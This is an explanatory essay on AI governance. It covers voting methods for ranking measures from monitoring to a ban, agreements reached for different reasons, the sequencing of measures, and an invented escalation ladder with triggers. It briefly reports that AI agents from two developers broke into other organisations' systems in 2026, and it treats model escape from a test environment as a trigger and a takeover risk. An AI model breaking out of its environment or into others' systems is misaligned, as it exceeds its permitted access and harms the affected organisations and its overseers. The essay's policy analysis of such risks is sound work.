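A government that has ranked the four measures may still need help from people who rank them differently. Developers hold most of the information, legislators have to pass the law, and a moratorium requires other states to join. These parties may never agree on which measure is best, but they can still act together if they find a fair way to combine their rankings, a step they all support for their own reasons, or a sequence in which stronger measures start only when certain evidence appears.

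### Combining different rankings

In an invented example, a government consults three groups and gives each of them one vote.

| Choice | Industry | Safety institute | Campaigners |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Code | Monitoring | Ban |
| Second | Monitoring | Moratorium | Moratorium |
| Third | Moratorium | Code | Monitoring |
| Fourth | Ban | Ban | Code |

Counting first choices produces a tie, because the code, monitoring and the ban get one each, but comparing the measures two at a time produces a winner. The institute and the campaigners prefer monitoring to the code, while industry and the institute prefer monitoring to both the moratorium and the ban. Monitoring therefore beats each alternative by two votes to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls such an option a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French thinker Nicolas de Condorcet.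 The economist Eric Maskin argues that choosing the Condorcet winner fits democratic principles, including the will of the majority, better than counting first choices or holding run-offs.

The result depends on who has a vote. If the campaigners belonged to two organisations with the same ranking and one vote each, monitoring and the moratorium would tie at two votes each. The government should therefore decide whom to consult, and how much each group counts, before it sees the rankings.

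A small change in one group's ranking can leave the government with no winner. Suppose the campaigners come to think that monitoring would only give ministers an excuse to wait, and move it to last place, below the code. Now the code beats monitoring, monitoring beats the moratorium, and the moratorium beats the code, each by two votes to one. Each group's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Felsenthal (2010) notes that all known voting procedures suffer from this paradox. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved more generally that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy five conditions that all seem reasonable. A different voting rule may produce a winner, but only by giving up one of those conditions.

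In a cycle, whoever sets the agenda can get the measure they want by saving it for the final vote. If the groups vote first between the code and monitoring, and then between the winner and the moratorium, the moratorium wins. If they start with monitoring and the moratorium and bring in the code last, the code wins.

The groups can at least drop the ban, which loses to each of the other three measures. One way to choose among the rest is the Borda count, which gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. Here the code, monitoring and the moratorium get five points each and the ban gets three, so the deadlock remains.

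Rankings leave out how strongly people feel. The economist Amartya Sen concluded from Arrow's theorem that good collective decisions need more information than rankings provide. The groups could, for example, mark each remaining measure out of ten:

| | Code | Monitoring | Moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Safety institute | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Campaigners | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 16 | 19 | 16 |

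Monitoring wins because industry is nearly as happy with it as with the code. But a group can change the result by exaggerating its marks. If the campaigners raised their mark for the moratorium to ten and cut their mark for monitoring to zero, the moratorium would win by 19 to 18. Scoring therefore works best when the groups have to give reasons for their marks.

Another solution is to agree before the vote on a default, which stands unless a large majority supports something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such rules favour one option, but that this can be justifiable, as with the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial. If monitoring were the default and only a unanimous vote could replace it, monitoring would stay in place despite the cycle. If the default were a halt, developers would have to persuade everyone else before they could resume. Choosing the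 default is therefore another way to decide who bears the burden of proof.

Voting has a further advantage when a disagreement about measures comes down to a factual question, as some do, such as whether tests during training can reveal a dangerous model in time. Condorcet showed that if people judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is more reliable than any one of them. Three experts who are each right 60% of the time reach a correct majority verdict about 65% of the time, and a larger panel does better. The government could put the factual question to a panel first and ask the groups about measures afterwards. The experts would have to be independent, however. If all three had relied on the same company's report, their agreement would be little better evidence than one expert's opinion.

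### Agreeing on a step for different reasons

People often support the same action without sharing a theory of why it is right. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. For example, people can pass a law to protect endangered species without settling their differences over why, though some may feel a duty to nature, some may want stable ecosystems, and others may think an obscure plant might yield a medicine.

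Sunstein gives the example of the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members could not agree on a ranking. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but nobody had the detailed evidence this required. The commission gave up on both theories and based its guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had imposed in the past.

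Sunstein thinks such agreements save time, let people with different values live together, and leave room for views to change. They also make defeat easier to accept, since the losing side will "lose a decision, but not the world". A company can accept compulsory reporting without conceding that AI might kill everyone, and it can still argue against a moratorium later. But he warns that agreement does not make a decision good. Everyone might understand a rule that forbade anyone under 20 to work, but it would still be unjust and inefficient.

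People with opposed forecasts have already agreed on some measures for monitoring AI. In April 2025, *AI 2027* predicted that AI would transform the world within about a decade, with progress speeding up sharply once AI could automate AI research, while *AI as Normal Technology* predicted gradual change, like that brought by electricity. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two groups of writers jointly recommended that developers be required to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors evaluate systems during training as well as at the end, and that governments build the expertise to follow the industry. Both groups also thought that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous, though one doubted that it would happen.

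The two sides agree on particular practices, but not on a ban or a moratorium. They did not reach this agreement by compromising between their forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views.

*Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter from AI company staff, also brought together people who disagree. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the signatories included chief executives and chief scientists from competing companies. Because the letter asks only for the means to slow down, people who want a halt next year and people who hope never to need one can both sign it. Fortune (2026) calls its language "notably careful and slightly vague". That vagueness probably attracted signatures, but it postpones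 the decision about when to slow down.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommend incompletely theorised agreements for AI policy. They wanted to bring together researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased software and surveillance, and those who worry about far more powerful systems in the future. Both groups might, for different reasons, support rules for military AI or limits on publishing research that criminals could misuse. Stix and Maas think this approach suits urgent practical problems where the underlying dispute will not end soon.

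They also cite two historical cases. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed missile defences kept to a few concrete policy goals, built links with officials and with Soviet colleagues, and helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, split publicly in 2003 and may have missed a chance to shape policy. These cases make it plausible that politicians listen more readily to experts who ask for the same thing, though two cases are too few to prove that unity was the cause.

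According to Stix and Maas, such agreements have three weaknesses. They are brittle, because the parties have not worked out where their agreement ends. They can also end a discussion too early, as when two groups settle for an acceptable policy but another year of argument might have led them to one they both preferred. Finally, people may agree only on a vague principle, which Stix and Maas call a "worst-of-both-worlds" outcome because it hides the disagreement without producing any action. Agreeing on a certification scheme that names its safety tests, rather than on a promise of "responsible AI development", avoids this last problem.

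All three weaknesses could affect an agreement on monitoring in the voting example. Industry might support annual reports hoping to avoid stricter rules, while campaigners support them hoping to collect evidence for a ban. If the first report then showed that a model could help to make a virus, the groups would disagree about what to do. Industry could block any change by refusing to discuss anything more, and the groups would have settled for too little. To prevent this, they can agree at the outset on what will follow from particular findings, even if they disagree about how likely those findings are.

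### Putting measures together in the right order

The voting example treats the measures as alternatives, but a government can adopt several of them, and they often work better together. Monitoring makes a moratorium verifiable, because inspectors who already know where the chips are can tell whether a state has stopped training. As Notebookcheck points out, *Pacing the Frontier* seeks a slowdown that others can verify. A code of practice can help end a moratorium by specifying the tests that a model must pass before training resumes. Without these tests, governments would have to negotiate the end of the moratorium while companies pressed them to hurry.

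Measures can also conflict with one another. Heavy criminal penalties under a ban may lead developers to hide the incidents that monitoring is meant to reveal. If a code sets a safety standard that nobody can meet, a moratorium tied to that standard becomes a ban in practice. The drafters of a package should check each pair of measures for such conflicts.

The order matters because some measures become harder to adopt later. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and judges five almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse and four reversible. The table gives examples, with steps that Barnett recommends or discusses.

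| What could happen | Can governments reverse it? | What could prevent it or limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips spread to many places that nobody tracks | With difficulty | Locate existing chips, stop smuggling and require new chips to report their location |
| Many more countries learn to make AI chips | With difficulty | Limit exports of chip-making equipment |
| Training comes to need far less computing power | Almost impossible | Restrict some research during a halt |
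| A developer trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible | Track abilities and stop training in time |
| States refuse to let inspectors in | Yes | Share information and build trust beforehand |

A dangerous model is hard to get rid of because it takes far less hardware to run than to train. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, whereas a few chips can run it afterwards. Developers also make many copies of a model during training, and a company that deleted them all could not prove it to a suspicious government. A moratorium that started after someone had built such a model would have to control small computers as well as large data centres.

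Nobody knows how long governments have to act. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. Training that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years at the lower rate, which inspectors might still find, but only about three chips at the higher rate. Barnett thinks there will be no clear sign that governments have passed a point of no return, and so advises them to act early.

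The steps that Barnett recommends, such as tracking chips and AI abilities, would not stop anyone from developing AI. They would also help a government that wanted only to slow AI or make it safer, since this takes largely the same equipment and inspectors as a halt. In the invented loss figures used earlier to rank the measures, a moratorium reduces the loss from a severe danger by 40 points more than monitoring does. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the danger will prove severe, and that a moratorium can work only if someone has already tracked the chips. Tracking is then worth up to 0.2 × 40 = 8 points, even though the government will probably never need the moratorium.

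One objection is that these steps would do more harm than Barnett implies. Selling fewer chips directly to small buyers would make universities and start-ups depend on a few large cloud companies. Limits on chip-making equipment would hold back countries that want their own industry, and might make them less willing to join a treaty. The argument that nobody can see the point of no return could also justify almost any restriction, so it needs a limit on how much harm a restriction may do. It is a good reason to start keeping records of chips now, but a much weaker one for an immediate ban.

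In 1980 the technology scholar David Collingridge described a problem now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can easily change it but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they understand the effects, the technology is part of daily life and changing it is slow and expensive. Waiting for better evidence on AI makes it harder to change in the same way, because each year more companies, hospitals and armies depend on it, and more voters have jobs or savings that a halt would threaten.

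Collingridge recommended proceeding by trial and error, in small, reversible steps, while learning as quickly and cheaply as possible. This is sensible for most uses of AI, but it fails if the first serious error is irreversible, as the escape of an uncontrollable system might be. A government can address both halves of the dilemma by starting with measures that produce information (tests and incident reports) and measures that preserve its power to act later (chip tracking and a treaty drafted in advance). It can then postpone the more burdensome measures.

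### A sample ladder

A ladder is a package in which each stronger measure has its own trigger. International banking already has a system like this. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British policy institute Chatham House, describes how regulators score banks on their importance to the financial system. A bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital, so officials do not have to win a new political argument each time.

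Governments have already restricted AI models because of findings about their capabilities. Fortune reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were unavailable for several weeks in 2026 while the company complied with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials found that its capabilities were similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. Governments can therefore act quickly on a test result when they have the legal power. Under a ladder, developers would know beforehand what consequences each result would have.

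The ladder below is invented, and a government could choose different numbers.

| Step | Trigger | What starts | Who decides | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None; it starts at once | Compulsory reports and outside tests from training onwards, and chip tracking | The legislature | Every year |
| 2 | A model passes a set score on official tests of hacking or weapons design | Binding code for its developer, with stronger security and outside checks before internal use | The regulator, within 14 days | After six months |
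| 3 | A model escapes its test environment and enters another organisation's systems | Halt to training and internal use of that model | The regulator, within 24 hours, with a right of appeal to a court | Every 30 days; the halt lapses unless the regulator renews it |
| 4 | Step 3 applies to two developers within 12 months | Verified international moratorium on training above an agreed limit | A council of member states, by a two-thirds vote within 30 days | Every six months; it ends when a model can pass the code's safety tests |
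| 5 | The moratorium lasts two years and researchers still have no reliable safety test | Ban on training superintelligence, while work on narrower systems resumes under the code | National legislatures | Every two years |

The three groups in the voting example could all accept this ladder, for different reasons. Campaigners get a written path to a moratorium and possibly a ban, industry learns what to expect, and the institute gets decisions that depend on evidence. Their disagreement about the danger makes the bargain easier. If industry thinks there is a 5% chance of reaching step 4, and a moratorium would cost it $100 billion, the expected cost of accepting that step is $5 billion. Campaigners who put the chance at 60% will think they have gained a great deal. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that no laboratory can risk slowing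 down alone, so companies may also prefer a rule that binds their rivals at the same time.

Before the parties adopt a ladder, they can test it on past events to see what it would commit them to. In 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, so this ladder would probably have reached step 4, the moratorium. Parties who think that would have been the right response have a reason to keep the trigger as it is, while those who think it would have been absurd should argue for a stricter one, such as an escape that causes serious harm.

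### Preparing for a crisis

The upper steps depend on states that may refuse to cooperate until something goes badly wrong. Wilkinson and colleagues think binding international rules for AI are nearly impossible at present, mainly because the United States and China put national advantage first. They expect that a crisis might briefly change this, as the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 did for nuclear safety, so they want governments to prepare in advance.

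One of their recommendations is to draft treaties before anyone is ready to sign them. A draft agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, was ready years before countries adopted it in 2016 as the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol. For step 4 of the ladder, states could draft the moratorium now, including its training limit, inspection rules and voting system, and decide later whether to activate it.

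Wilkinson and colleagues also want national emergency powers that start automatically under defined conditions. These would let officials demand data quickly, restrict an AI system temporarily and alert other countries. Courts would limit the powers, and officials would have to be open about how they used them. Review dates can also limit such powers, but the drafters must decide what happens if nobody carries out the review. If a halt then lapses, developers gain from delaying the review, but if it continues, a temporary power may become permanent. In the sample ladder, the halt of a single model lapses after 30 days because one regulator imposed it alone, but the moratorium continues until a model passes the tests.

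Three earlier crises suggest when preparation works. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments created new rules fairly quickly, because all the major economies had suffered, experts understood how the damage had spread, and central banks already had the necessary powers. The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers within a day and led Britain to reorganise its response to such attacks, but it changed little internationally. COVID-19 killed many more people but led to hardly any lasting international arrangements. Countries argued about the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization could not enforce its advice.

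The comparison suggests that a disaster does not automatically lead to good rules, though three cases chosen for their differences cannot establish a general law. An AI incident could easily resemble COVID-19 if each country blamed another's laboratory. A ladder's triggers should therefore depend on facts that several countries can check, such as whether a model has entered a particular network, rather than on who was at fault. States could agree beforehand on a joint team to investigate.

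### How ladders fail

A trigger is useless if nobody measures it. Companies could measure "when AI does most AI research" by hours of work, lines of code or useful discoveries and get very different answers. A trigger therefore needs a named test, someone independent to run it, a budget and a publication date. It also needs a rule for missing results, because otherwise a developer could avoid step 2 by postponing the test. The simplest rule is to treat a late result as if the model had crossed the threshold.

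People may also move a threshold when a model is about to reach it. Industry can readily agree to the ladder while it estimates that step 4 is only 5% likely, but if the chance rises to 50%, the expected cost rises from $5 billion to $50 billion and companies will lobby for a change. Some changes are legitimate, since a test can turn out to measure the wrong thing. A law can allow for this by letting the regulator tighten a threshold immediately but requiring it to delay any relaxation, perhaps for a year, and apply it only to models whose training starts after the delay. The regulator would have to publish its reasons, and the company whose model was close to the threshold would have no part in the decision.

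A ladder fails most seriously when harm arrives in one step, because it depends on a smaller incident coming before a larger one and on people having time to respond. In the sample ladder, if outside tests take place every 90 days, the regulator takes 14 days to confirm a result and the council takes another 30 to decide, a moratorium might start 134 days after a dangerous ability first appeared. An ability that doubled every month would have grown more than twentyfold by then. With weekly tests, two days for confirmation and an automatic halt, the delay would be nine days and the ability would have grown by about a quarter.

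Faster tests and automatic halts help only if warning signs appear before the danger does. Barnett doubts that governments can count on such signs, because nobody knows what abilities a model will have before its developer trains it. Supporters of an immediate moratorium can therefore argue that a ladder starts too low. Both sides could accept a compromise in which the starting step depends on how much more computing power a developer plans to use than it did for its last model. A developer planning to use twice as much would start at step 1, while one planning to use 50 times as much would need the regulator's approval first.
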